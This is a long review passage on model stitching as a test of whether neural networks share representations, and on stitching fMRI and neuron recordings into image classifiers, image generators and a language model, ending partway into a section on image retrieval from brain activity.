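Training the same convolutional network twice on the same images can give different weights. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to find out whether such differences were genuine or only apparent. They called two representations equivalent if some map turns one into the other for every image. But such a map always exists if the first representation keeps enough information to rebuild the image, since one could rebuild the image and run it through the second network. The existence of a map therefore means little unless the map is simple. Lenc and Vedaldi used simple stitching layers to swap parts between networks, and judged equivalence by how well the resulting "Franken-CNNs" performed.

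Two groups took up the method again in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights. They found that a single affine layer could match the networks' internal representations with surprisingly high accuracy.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, contrasted two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the novel's opening line about happy families, all successful networks have roughly the same ones. To decide between them, Bansal and colleagues measured the stitching penalty, which is the error of the stitched network minus the error of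 the receiver alone. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5 points between a network trained on labelled images and one trained without labels. Senders trained on more data, for longer or with wider layers improved weaker receivers, which a symmetric similarity score could not reveal. An untrained sender gave a large penalty, especially at late layers, so T was not simply learning the task itself.

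Bansal and colleagues also compared stitching with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that, like RSA, compares how two systems arrange the same items. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every embedding lowers CKA even though nothing useful has changed, whereas a stitching layer can discard the extra numbers. In some of their cases, two networks that differed only in their starting weights stitched together well even though their CKA was close to 0.

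*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives an upper bound on the error after stitching from a kernel-based measure of alignment. Such a bound can guarantee a small error when alignment is high but implies nothing about the error when alignment is low. It is therefore compatible with the results of Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) in *KLAS*, where the geometric measure CKA found only 5.5% of a set of good joins between a small and a large vision transformer. Their own measure, which compares the class predictions that simple classifiers make from each layer, found 88.9%.

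### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

Task loss matching fits T so that the stitched network gives the right answers.

1. Pass a labelled image through the frozen sender, then T, then the frozen receiver, to get a score for each class.
2. Calculate the loss, which is high when the correct class has a low score.
3. Work backwards through the receiver to find how each number in T should change to reduce the loss, and change only those numbers.
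4. Repeat for the whole training set, usually many times.

Direct matching ignores the answers and fits T so that its output looks like the receiver's normal activations.

1. Pass an image through both networks, and record the sender's activations at layer i and the receiver's own activations at layer j.
2. For each position in the grid, write down one requirement: T applied to the sender's list should equal the receiver's list.
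3. Solve for all the requirements together by least squares, as for the linear maps between embeddings.

Direct matching needs no labels. It can also work with few images, because each image supplies a requirement for every position.

Direct matching and task loss matching can produce different maps. Suppose the receiver's remaining layers only compare two numbers, answering "cat" if the first is larger and "dog" if the second is. On real photographs, these numbers are about (3, 1) for cats and (1, 3) for dogs, while the sender produces (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs. Direct matching finds the map that sends cats to (3, 1) and dogs to (1, 3). Task loss matching may instead send cats to (30, −10) and dogs to (−10, 30), because the usual loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the two numbers grows. Both stitched networks classify perfectly, but the second relies on activations that no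 photograph would produce in the receiver.

### Layers that fail to match themselves

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, showed that something like this happens in real networks. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks, which are convolutional, and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying only the random starting weights within each type. They then stitched every layer to every other, both within a network and between networks of the same type, and set two sanity checks. Each layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same depth in another network of the same design.

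The table gives the percentage of cases in which each measure picked the right layer. The ResNet has eight candidate layers and the transformer has twelve, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNet and about 8.3% for the transformer.

| Measure | Within a network, ResNet-18 | Within a network, ViT-Ti | Between networks, ResNet-18 | Between networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
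| Task loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| Guessing | 12.50 | 8.33 | 12.50 | 8.33 |

Within the transformers, task loss matching picked the right layer in only 29 of 120 cases. In the rest, it rated another layer as more similar to the target layer than the target layer itself. When many stitches reach nearly full accuracy, a tiny difference can decide which ranks first, so this count may exaggerate the problem somewhat. But Balogh and Jelasity also found that layers far apart could score as high as a layer stitched to itself, which is implausible if early layers detect generic patterns and late ones sort images into classes.

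Their explanation is that task loss matching produces out-of-distribution activations, meaning ones unlike any that the receiver gets from its own earlier layers. To test this, they trained a separate detector for each layer to recognise that layer's normal activations. The detectors' scores ran from 0.5, where the detector can't tell stitched activations from normal ones, to 1, where it separates them completely. With task loss matching, most scores were close to 1, although the stitched networks classified very well. The exceptions were mainly early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Every stitch started from the direct matching solution, which leaves the activations unchanged when a layer is stitched to itself. Even so, task training moved some of these self-stitching maps away from that perfect solution, so that they produced out-of-distribution activations. Direct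 matching, by contrast, indicated high similarity only when the activations looked normal, and low similarity when they did not.

Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether the measures track how accurately a simple classifier performs on a layer's activations. In one test they removed more and more directions from the activations, and in another they compared layers across networks with different starting weights. In both, they correlated each measure with the change in the classifier's accuracy. Direct matching scored by accuracy had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 across three image datasets and both types of network. CKA's correlation was as low as 0.63 in the first test.

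Direct matching is therefore the better measure of similarity, but it isn't a complete solution. Between transformers, the accuracy version was barely better than guessing, and even CKA picked the right layer only about a third of the time, though neighbouring transformer layers may be too alike for the check to be fair. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers, and they caution that they don't know how the problem depends on task difficulty or model size.

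### When a stitch fails

Balogh and Jelasity still considered task loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are *not* similar. If a method that is free to use strange activations cannot join the two networks successfully, presumably no method can. Results with larger models cast doubt on this reasoning.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2 to SigLIP2, an image model trained with text. Both models have 24 layers. The task was to classify satellite images, and T was a small two-layer network instead of an affine map. At layer 2, task loss matching from a random start reached only 25.1% accuracy, while a simple classifier scored 46.7% on top of DINOv2 alone and 53.5% on top of SigLIP2 alone. On this evidence, the two models look incompatible at layer 2.

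A failed stitch may mean only that the search for T went badly. Mai and colleagues first fitted T so that the stitched network's final output matched SigLIP2's, then trained it on the task, and accuracy at the same layer rose to 51.7%. They suggest that the problem lies in the fitting, because the error signal has to pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach T and provides little useful guidance by then. Starting the task training from a direct matching solution raised accuracy only to 33.1%. At early layers, direct matching left a small mismatch at the join but a much larger one at the output, probably because the frozen layers amplified it.

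At later layers, the stitched networks outperformed both of the models they came from, reaching about 72%. Some of that gain could come from T itself, because it is trainable and can adapt to satellite images. To check, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of layer into DINOv2 alone and into SigLIP2 alone, and the mixed networks still did better. They conclude that the models have complementary strengths. This is useful for engineering, but it doesn't fit well with the Anna Karenina scenario, since two models with the same representations would have nothing to add to each other.

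### Joining networks that use different information

Successful stitches can also be misleading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when a late layer fed a much earlier one. They still considered stitching a meaningful comparison, arguing that two representations that serve similar purposes must in some sense hold similar information.

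Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested that assumption with networks whose information they could control. They took images of handwritten digits and gave each digit its own background colour, so that either the shape or the colour reveals the answer. They trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, which forced it to use shape, and another on images where only the colour mattered. When they fitted T by task loss on the coloured digits, the colour network's early layers could replace the shape network's at every point they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

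The colour network may have passed on shape information that it never used itself, so Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour, without digits. They joined it to a receiver trained on greyscale digits and fitted T on colour patches. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, against 99% for the receiver on its own task. They then replaced the sender with ten random lists of numbers, one per class. They made thousands of noisy copies of each list and fed these through T into the digit network, and accuracy was again 100%. When they used similar noise clusters with a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest stitching points, 96.6% at the third and 100% from then on. The same network scores 76.1% on real photographs.

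The likely explanation is clustering. If the sender's activations for each class form a tight group, T only has to map each group to activations that the receiver assigns to the right class, whatever produced the groups. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely around each cluster, accuracy dropped. They also stitched a digit network to itself and trained T to label each digit as the next one up, so that a 0 became a 1. This also worked, particularly at later layers, even though the network must represent a 0 and a 1 differently to tell them apart.

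Some of their examples are weaker than others. In one, ImageNet photographs passed through the first part of an ImageNet network and then the last part of a network trained on birdsong. Accuracy was 88.4%, higher than the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own recordings. But the networks were joined just before the final layer, so the receiver was only a linear classifier, and an affine map in front of a linear classifier can turn it into nearly any other. At the earliest join, accuracy was 15.4% on ten classes. The experiments with colour patches and noise also departed from the usual procedure by using data that the receiver was never trained to handle. The first colour-and-shape experiment followed the usual procedure, and it is enough to refute the idea that a successful stitch implies that two networks represent the same information.

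### Checking what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trace the problem to what each network ignores. A network that relies on one coloured pixel treats any two images that share that pixel as nearly the same, whatever else they contain. Standard stitching doesn't test for this because it uses only ordinary images.

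1. Take a training photograph, say of a cat.
2. Start from random noise, and adjust it until the sender's activations at layer i are almost the same as for the cat. The result may look nothing like a cat.
3. Pass this synthetic image through the complete receiving network, and fit T so that the stitched network responds to the image in the same way.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary photographs.

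If the receiving network ignores the same differences as the sender, it also responds to the synthetic image as it would to a cat, and T learns a useful map. Otherwise, T learns to turn the sender's cat activations into the receiving network's response to the noise, and the stitched network fails on real cats.

Athanasiadis and colleagues paired four senders with one receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the same network, one with different starting weights, one pretrained without labels, and one trained on images in which the colour of a small added pixel pattern revealed the class. Both ordinary stitching and direct matching gave high similarity at deep layers for all four, so matching the receiver's activations does not fully prevent the problem that Smith and colleagues found. In the new test, similarity fell more sharply the more the sender differed from the receiver,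 and for the pixel-trained sender it quickly dropped to chance. The broad pattern held for other architectures and a larger image set.

The new test also changed an earlier conclusion about networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause errors. These networks had seemed functionally similar to standard ones on ordinary photographs. The new test showed that they differed from standard networks and were most similar to one another.

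Whether the stricter score is right depends on what similarity is supposed to mean. Two networks could agree on every natural photograph and still score poorly because they disagree on synthetic images that they would never be shown in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity for checking their method.

### Swapping only what drives behaviour

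Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, tightens the test in a different way, by asking whether two networks can exchange the part of their activity that drives behaviour, in both directions. For each network, the method learns a rotation Q that sorts the activity into relevant coordinates and everything else. It then takes the relevant coordinates from network A and puts them into network B, leaving the rest of B's activity in place:

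new activity in B = Q_B⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A ]

Here h_A and h_B are the two networks' activations, and D is a matrix that keeps the relevant coordinates and sets the others to zero. Grant also allows a change of scale. B then continues its computation from the new activations, and its behaviour should change to match the transplanted information.

The main examples are counting tasks, in which a network receives a series of items, then a signal, and has to produce the same number of responses. If network A has received five items and network B three, moving the count from A to B should make B respond as though it had received five. Grant transfers the count from A to B, from B to A, and within each network, and reports the lowest of the four accuracies.

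On two recurrent networks, which update a running state with each new item, the method needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, while ordinary stitching was nearly perfect with a map that let through only two. Grant gives two reasons for the difference. Stitching replaces the receiver's activity completely, so the map only has to produce one workable state for each correct behaviour, without the natural variation around it. The map can also use directions in the sender that don't affect the sender's own behaviour.

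The method also distinguished a recurrent network from a transformer trained on the same counting task. Their hidden activity was fairly similar by RSA and CKA, but the swaps largely failed. This fits earlier findings that the recurrent network keeps a running count, while the transformer recomputes the count at each step. In a trial with language models, swaps between models fine-tuned to be toxic worked better than swaps between toxic and non-toxic ones.

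Grant also developed a version for systems whose activity researchers can record but not alter, as is often the case with brains. It adds a requirement that the transplanted activity resemble recorded activity that goes with the expected behaviour. Grant tested it on two recurrent networks, at first treating one as if it could not be altered. Grant then swapped activity into that network, and the new version did better than ordinary stitching. Researchers who could not alter the system would be unable to run that final check, and Grant notes that a brain study would still need some form of stimulation. The tasks were mostly simple, and the method does not guarantee that the chosen coordinates are free of irrelevant activity.

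### Moving features between language models

Accuracy and counting are fairly coarse measures of what a stitch transfers. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied individual features, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or the end of a list. They used direct matching to fit two affine maps together, one from a smaller model to a larger one of the same family and one back, with a penalty to make the maps undo each other.

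The first test measured how well the stitched models predicted the next word, using a loss for which lower is better. The small GPT-2 model has a loss of 3.07 and the medium one 2.77. Joining the early layers of the small model to the later layers of the medium one gave 3.08, almost the same as the small model alone. Moving activity from the small model to the medium one and back raised the loss by less than 1%, so the map lost very little. Google's Gemma models did less well. The 2-billion-parameter model feeding the 9-billion-parameter one had a loss of 3.28, worse than either by itself (2.52 and 2.36).

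Chen and colleagues then used the maps to move tools built for one model into another. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. An autoencoder transferred from a smaller model did worse than one trained fully on the larger model, but training it further took 30–50% less computation to reach a high standard than training from scratch. Classifiers trained to detect a concept in a small Pythia model worked about as well on the next size up as classifiers trained there directly. Directions that make a model answer in a particular language transferred for only some languages.

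To see which features transfer best, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They labelled a feature structural if it was active for every version, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic if it was active for only some. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which a smaller model has no room for.

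One transferred feature reduced the activity of a later component in both the small and medium GPT-2 models, but in the medium model it also increased the activity of another. All the model pairs came from one family, with the same training data and the same way of splitting text into words, so the results probably overstate how well features would transfer between unrelated models.

### What a working stitch establishes

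A successful stitch with a simple T shows that the sender's activations contain enough information for the task, and that a simple map can make this information usable by the receiver. The simplicity of the map matters because an image's raw pixels also contain everything needed to classify it, yet no affine map would make them usable by a network's last layer. If T was fitted by direct matching, the stitch is also evidence that the information can take much the same form as the receiver's own activations.

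A successful stitch is also evidence about one direction only. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that stitches often work better one way than the other, because one representation has lost information that the other keeps. For example, a layer that separates dog breeds can be stitched into a network that only needs to separate dogs from cats, but the reverse stitch may fail because the second network may not have kept the differences between breeds. Bagheri (2026) points out in *Neural Interoperability Protocols* that success with one pair of networks also doesn't show what a third would need in order to join them.

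A stitch can work even if the sender and the receiver compute different things. It tests what information is available at the join, and networks can arrive at the same information in different ways. For example, one network might keep a running count while another recounts from the beginning each time. Both could hold the number five in a form that a linear map can read, but they would respond differently if the stored count were changed, because the second network would count again.

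## Can brain activity take the place of a network's own activity?

A stitched network can use brain activity in place of another artificial network's activity. A map feeds fMRI responses or recordings from neurons into the middle of an image classifier, and the remaining layers then classify the object without receiving the image. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) used this method to test a widely repeated claim about how neural networks resemble the visual system.

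### Early areas and early layers

The claim concerns the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that help recognise objects. It starts at the back of the brain with V1, the primary visual cortex, continues through V2, V3 and V4, and in monkeys ends in the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Cells in V1 respond mostly to simple local features such as edges, and many cells in IT respond to whole objects. A convolutional network trained to classify photographs also starts with local features and ends with object classes. Since 2014, many studies have found that the network's early layers best match early areas of the stream and its late layers best match late areas.

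For example, Cichy and colleagues used RSA to compare each of a network's eight layers with fMRI patterns across the cortex (*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, 2016). The low layers resembled activity only in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, while the high layers resembled activity further forward. *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* (2023) reports the same order using encoding models, and *STSBench* (2026) describes it as established.

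Sexton and Love object that all these comparisons measure shared variance, or how much brain and model activity vary together. The main source of variation in a brain area may not be what helps to identify an object. If 90% of a V1 voxel's response to pictures depends on edges and 10% on the kind of object, an early layer will predict the voxel much better than a late one, even though the 10% is the part that directly indicates what the object is.

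Their stricter criterion is substitution. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, the network should give the right answer when activity from that area replaces the layer's own activations. For example, feeding V4 activity from a monkey looking at a car into the layer that supposedly matches V4 should make the network answer "car".

### How the substitution works

Sexton and Love trained a version of VGG-16 that takes images 64 pixels wide. The network has 13 convolutional layers followed by three others. Its first layer outputs 262,144 numbers for each image, and its last convolutional layer outputs 8,192. Sexton and Love used the following procedure for each pair of a brain area and a layer.

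1. Show the network the same images that the person or monkey saw, and record the layer's activations.
2. Divide the images into eight equal parts. On seven of them, fit a linear map from the area's activity to the layer's activations.
3. For the images in the eighth part, apply the map to the brain activity, put the result in place of the layer's activations, and let the remaining layers, which stay frozen, produce an answer.
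4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test.

This is direct matching. Sexton and Love also tried task loss matching, and got a similar pattern with lower accuracy.

They applied the procedure to three existing datasets. The details of the brain areas come from their preprint, *Directly interfacing brain and deep networks exposes non-hierarchical visual processing* (2021).

| Dataset | Subjects | Images | Brain data |
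|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD5000 | 3 people | 1,916 photographs from 958 classes | fMRI from 5 regions, with 180 to 1,218 voxels each |
| Generic Object Decoding | 5 people | 1,200 photographs from 150 classes | fMRI from 7 regions, with 316 to 1,031 voxels each |
| Macaque recordings | 2 monkeys | 3,200 greyscale images of 64 objects on unrelated backgrounds | Spike counts from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT |

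The people saw each photograph only once, so the fMRI data are noisy. The monkeys saw each image several times, and Sexton and Love averaged the counts for the main test.

For the fMRI data, Sexton and Love scored the network by the area under the curve (AUC). For two classes, such as cats and boats, the AUC estimates how often the network gives "cat" a higher probability when the image shows a cat than when it shows a boat. Averaged over all pairs of classes, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network. The macaque images didn't match the network's class labels, so for those data they measured how much the network's output when driven by brain activity differed from its output for the image itself.

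### Every area worked best through late layers

In both fMRI datasets, activity from every region, even V1, gave above-chance performance when fed into the network, and it worked best at a late layer. In the monkeys, activity from V4 and IT also worked best at late layers. Activity from the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, supported recognition of non-face objects about as well as activity from a region associated with object shape.

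The macaque recordings were not unusual. When Sexton and Love used the standard method of predicting each electrode's firing from the network's layers, they found the usual match between the order of visual regions and the order of layers.

They also trained three ordinary classifiers to name the class directly from the voxels, and these stayed near chance on both fMRI datasets. BOLD5000 has only two photographs per class, so a classifier had one or two examples of each class to learn from. The linear map only had to learn how voxels relate to general visual features, because VGG-16 had already learned from a million photographs how those features relate to classes. The network therefore supplied most of the knowledge of categories, and the brain data was needed only to select from it.

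This also explains why the map could work on new classes. For BOLD5000, Sexton and Love left out one class at a time, fitted the map on all the others and tested it on the missing one. Performance was as good as in the ordinary test, and better for one region, probably because each map had more training data. They ran this test at only one late layer, and VGG-16 had already trained on all the classes, so they were new only to the map.

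### Could the signal come back from later areas?

V1 is the first cortical stage of visual processing, so information about object classes would be surprising there. Sexton and Love suggest that it arrives from later areas through long-range feedback connections. fMRI is far too slow to separate this feedback from the first wave of activity, but the macaque recordings can help because each image appeared for only 100 milliseconds and the electrodes recorded individual spikes.

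They divided the recordings into 10-millisecond steps and repeated the substitution for each step. Both V4 and IT could drive the network from about 70 milliseconds after an image appeared. They then used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future. For raw spike counts, V4 predicted IT first, as expected if the signal travels forwards. For the measure of how well each area drove the network, IT predicted V4 first. Later, influence ran in both directions.

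The result is consistent with feedback but doesn't prove it. A third area that feeds both V4 and IT, with different delays, could produce the same pattern. IT also had nearly twice as many electrodes as V4, and a cleaner signal can look like the leading one in this kind of analysis. The recordings didn't include V1, where the substitution result is most surprising.

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found separate evidence that feedback or repeated processing matters for recognition. They collected hundreds of images that were hard for networks but not for monkeys. The activity that identified the object appeared in IT about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for easier ones, and purely feedforward networks predicted this activity poorly. Very deep networks, and shallower ones with recurrent connections, predicted it better. These results support recurrence in general but do not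 show that object information flows back as far as V1.

### Are late layers simply easier to drive?

Another explanation is that early layers need better data than the scanner can provide. Sexton and Love answer that a claim of correspondence requires good data anyway, since nobody would claim that a single noisy neuron corresponds to an early layer. This defends their criterion, but if the V1 recordings lack the detail that an early layer needs, the test shows only that those recordings can't replace the layer. It leaves open whether V1's full activity could.

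The number of voxels raises a similar doubt. A linear map from 700 voxels can vary its output in at most 700 directions, while the first layer has 262,144 units. Sexton and Love correctly point out that the layer's size doesn't make the fit harder, because each unit gets its own regression, but the limit on directions remains.

Their best answer to both doubts is a control in which they compressed the pixels of each BOLD5000 photograph to 1,200 numbers and used these in place of brain data, with the rest of the procedure nearly unchanged. Accuracy was highest at the second of the 13 convolutional layers. A list of about the same length as a brain response can therefore drive an early layer, and the method is not inherently biased toward late ones. But the pixel data contained no measurement noise. A more informative control would add as much noise to the pixels as fMRI has and test whether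 the best layer moves later.

Errors might also grow as they pass through the network, which would put early layers at a disadvantage. To test this, Sexton and Love added random noise with four times each unit's normal spread to the activations at different layers, and measured the damage at the last convolutional layer. Noise added just before that layer did much more damage than noise added further back, so the network was removing errors, not amplifying them. However, a map fitted to noisy data makes errors that are not random. For example, it tends to pull all its predictions towards the average image. Mai and colleagues found that such errors grew in vision transformers, where a small mismatch at an early join became a large one at the output. The question is still open for VGG-16, which is a different kind of network.

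Late layers may also tolerate more error. They group images by class, so a prediction that lands roughly in the right region gives the right answer, whereas an early layer needs the right edges in the right places. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, clusters of pure noise could drive late layers but not the earliest ones, which suggests that a late layer may require little. V1 could also separate some classes without recognising objects, since aeroplanes often appear against a plain sky and boats above a horizontal line.

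The substitution test also runs in only one direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* argues that two representations are functionally similar only if good maps exist in both directions. Sexton and Love map from the brain to the network, while the standard analysis of their macaque data predicts the brain from the network. The two results are compatible if V4 mostly reflects simpler features but also contains some information about objects. The simpler features would determine which layer best predicts V4, and the object information would determine where V4 can best drive the network.

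This evidence supports the conclusion that fMRI responses from early areas contain information that a linear map can turn into rough object categories. It doesn't show that early areas do the same work as late layers.

### What the critics and later studies add

In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, the philosophers of science Grujičić and Illari consider substitution a real advance because it at least ties the comparison to a task, whereas similarity scores may pick out features that play no part in recognising objects. They compare substitution to removing a component from an organism and testing whether it still works elsewhere. But they note that the "behaviour" is limited, since the network only outputs a label, and that the result depends entirely on the map.

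Grujičić and Illari's main criticism is that a different intervention supports a different match between layers and areas. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network's V4-like layer to design artificial images for monkeys. Some pushed chosen sites in V4 beyond their usual maximum activity, and others aimed to activate one site while silencing the rest. This success relied on the traditional order, in which V4 matches a middle layer, whereas Sexton and Love matched it to a late one. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the evidence doesn't yet determine which part of a network does the job of which brain area. They suggest building networks with an explicit hypothesis about which layer stands for which area.

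The conflict may be milder than they suggest, because controlling a neuron's firing requires a layer that predicts the firing, not one that performs the neuron's role in recognition. But their point about the choice of model has support from St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*. They trained networks on NSD to predict activity in V1 to V4 directly, instead of to classify objects. One network had a single chain of layers that served all four areas. Another had a separate branch for each area, and each branch had access to all of its own layers.

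The single-chain and branched networks predicted brain activity about equally well, except in V4, where the branched network was better for 68% of voxels. Only the single chain used more processing steps for later areas, though both networks learned that later areas take in larger parts of the picture. The familiar match between the order of layers and the order of brain areas therefore depends partly on how researchers build and train the network, and an accurate model of V4 doesn't need it. Even the best of these models explained only 37% to 78% of the predictable variation in an area. The two designs may capture different parts of the signal. The study didn't test for object information in V1.

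Grujičić and Illari knew of only two studies that had linked a network and a brain by intervening in one of them. Nobody appears to have repeated Sexton and Love's test on NSD, although the dataset would suit it well. NSD showed most photographs three times, so researchers could average one, two or three responses and check whether V1's best layer moves earlier as the noise falls.

### Replacing the classifier with an image generator

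Substituting brain activity for a network's own activity has had far more influence in image reconstruction, where the receiving network outputs a picture, than in Sexton and Love's work, where it outputs a class.

The usual choice is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. An embedding, often of a caption, guides each step. In 2023, Takagi and Nishimoto used linear regression to translate fMRI responses to photographs into two inputs for Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model. One was a compressed version of the photograph, which gave a rough initial image, and the other was the CLIP embedding of its captions, which guided the model as it added detail. Captions were needed only to fit the regression, and at test time both inputs were predicted from fMRI responses.

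Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023), in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, used a similar method with a different generator and added CLIP embeddings of the photographs. They left the large pretrained networks unchanged and fitted only ridge regressions from voxels to the networks' latent spaces. MindEye2 (Scotti et al., 2024) uses a non-linear map into CLIP's image space and a version of Stable Diffusion XL retrained to accept CLIP image embeddings instead of text.

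Some newer systems convert the brain signal to text and reconstruct the image from that text alone. In *Seeing Through the Brain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns an fMRI response into a list of objects with their attributes and rough positions, plus a background, and a diffusion model draws the scene from the list. Huang and colleagues chose text because fMRI responses were more similar to the language model T5's caption embeddings (CKA 0.56) than to CLIP's image embeddings (0.37). Their method reduced one measure of visual error by up to 6% compared with earlier systems. Any detail that isn't in the list has to come from the diffusion model.

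### How much does the generator supply?

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tried to answer this for the methods of Takagi and Nishimoto and of Ozcelik and VanRullen. They first shuffled each voxel's values across the NSD test images, which removed all information about which picture a person saw. They then ran Takagi and Nishimoto's method on the shuffled data, generated five images for each test photograph and kept the one most like it. Many of the results looked convincing. Takagi and Nishimoto had also selected the closest of five images when presenting their results, but Ozcelik and VanRullen had not.

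This is possible because NSD's photographs have limited variety. Shirakawa and colleagues found that they fall into about 40 groups, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, and that test photographs often closely resemble training ones. A generator that produces a typical tennis scene will therefore be roughly right for any tennis photograph. Both methods did much worse on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images differ from its training images. Given simple geometric shapes, they produced realistic pictures that looked little like the shapes. An older method that optimises an image to match predicted network activations worked on both datasets.

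Part of the problem lies in the map. The formula for ridge regression ends with a multiplication by Y, the table of training embeddings, so the prediction for a new response *x* takes the form

xW = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the embeddings of the training photographs and the weights m depend on the new response. Every prediction is thus a weighted sum of embeddings from training. If these form a few tight groups, the predictions can vary in only a few useful directions, and a new kind of picture may have no good combination to represent it. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, training on more varied groups reduced the problem.

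To see this in real data, they removed one group at a time from the training set, such as all skiing photographs, and tested the map on that group. Often, none of the predicted CLIP embeddings matched the right group. Yet when they tested only whether a prediction was closer to the correct photograph than to another random one, the score was often above chance. The AUC in Sexton and Love's test on unseen classes also compares pairs, so a score above 0.5 on a new class may reflect only coarse information, although BOLD5000's 958 classes provide much more varied training data than NSD's 40 groups.

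The image generator also limits how closely a reconstruction can match the photograph, and better brain data could not remove that limit. Shirakawa and colleagues gave each generator the photograph's true embeddings, which is what a perfect map from the brain would supply. The two text-guided methods produced images with the right subject but a different appearance. In Ozcelik and VanRullen's method, the features used for the rough initial image preserved the photograph well, but the CLIP-guided stage changed it.

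*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, concludes that a realistic image is weak evidence of reconstruction from the brain signal, because modern generators make almost everything look realistic. As the brain signal contributes less, the output moves towards the generator's typical picture for a class, but its quality doesn't drop. The review recommends comparing against a control signal that carries no information to estimate how much the output depends on the brain.

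### Talking to a language model through the brain

The same control gives a clearer measure when the receiver is a language model. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (Bosch, Anthes and colleagues, 2025) presents CorText, which connects fMRI responses from NSD to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. CorText divides the cortex into 100 regions and uses a small trained network for each one to turn its activity into a single token, the unit in which a language model receives text. These 100 tokens go in front of a question such as "What is in this picture?"

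In the first stage of training, Bosch and colleagues fitted the small networks by task loss matching and kept Llama frozen apart from some scaling layers. In the second, they also made small adjustments to Llama itself. They trained a separate system for each person and never gave it the photographs.

They scored captions by how well CLIP matched them to the photograph. For the first participant, the most common score was 0.81, against an average of 0.87 for captions that people wrote. A control system trained on shuffled brain data reached 0.46, mostly by giving nearly the same sentence every time. A generic, fluent sentence therefore gets about half the human score, and the brain data account for most of the rest. The comparison with humans slightly favors the system, because it sets a most common score against an average. A supplementary table lists 0.65 for this participant and 0.38 for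 the control.

Bosch and colleagues also removed all photographs of either zebras, surfers or aeroplanes from one participant's training data. The system then described zebras as horses or giraffes, often with the right kind of landscape. When it had to choose between the three words, it picked "zebra" and "surfer" correctly every time it gave a valid answer, and "aeroplane" in 58% of cases, where guessing would give 33%. A system trained without any of the three categories also did well, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on choosing whichever word the system had never learned to use. These results for new categories are better than those of Shirakawa and colleagues, but the test is easier because horses and skateboarders were still in the training data and Llama had already learned about zebras and surfers.

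The last experiment altered the brain data instead of the network. The researchers selected the 1% of points on the cortex that responded most strongly to faces, and artificially raised the activity there in responses to 20 scenes without people. The more they raised it, the more often the captions mentioned people. Lowering it in responses to 20 scenes with people had the opposite effect. This shows that CorText uses face-selective activity in a sensible way, but it doesn't show what the person would have seen, because nobody stimulated a brain.

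## How well can a seen image be retrieved from brain activity?

When a generator turns brain activity into a picture or a caption, it is hard to tell how much of the output came from the brain. Retrieval avoids this problem because the candidates are real photographs and the system only ranks them. Most recent systems follow the same steps.

1. Estimate the person's response to a photograph, often by averaging several showings.
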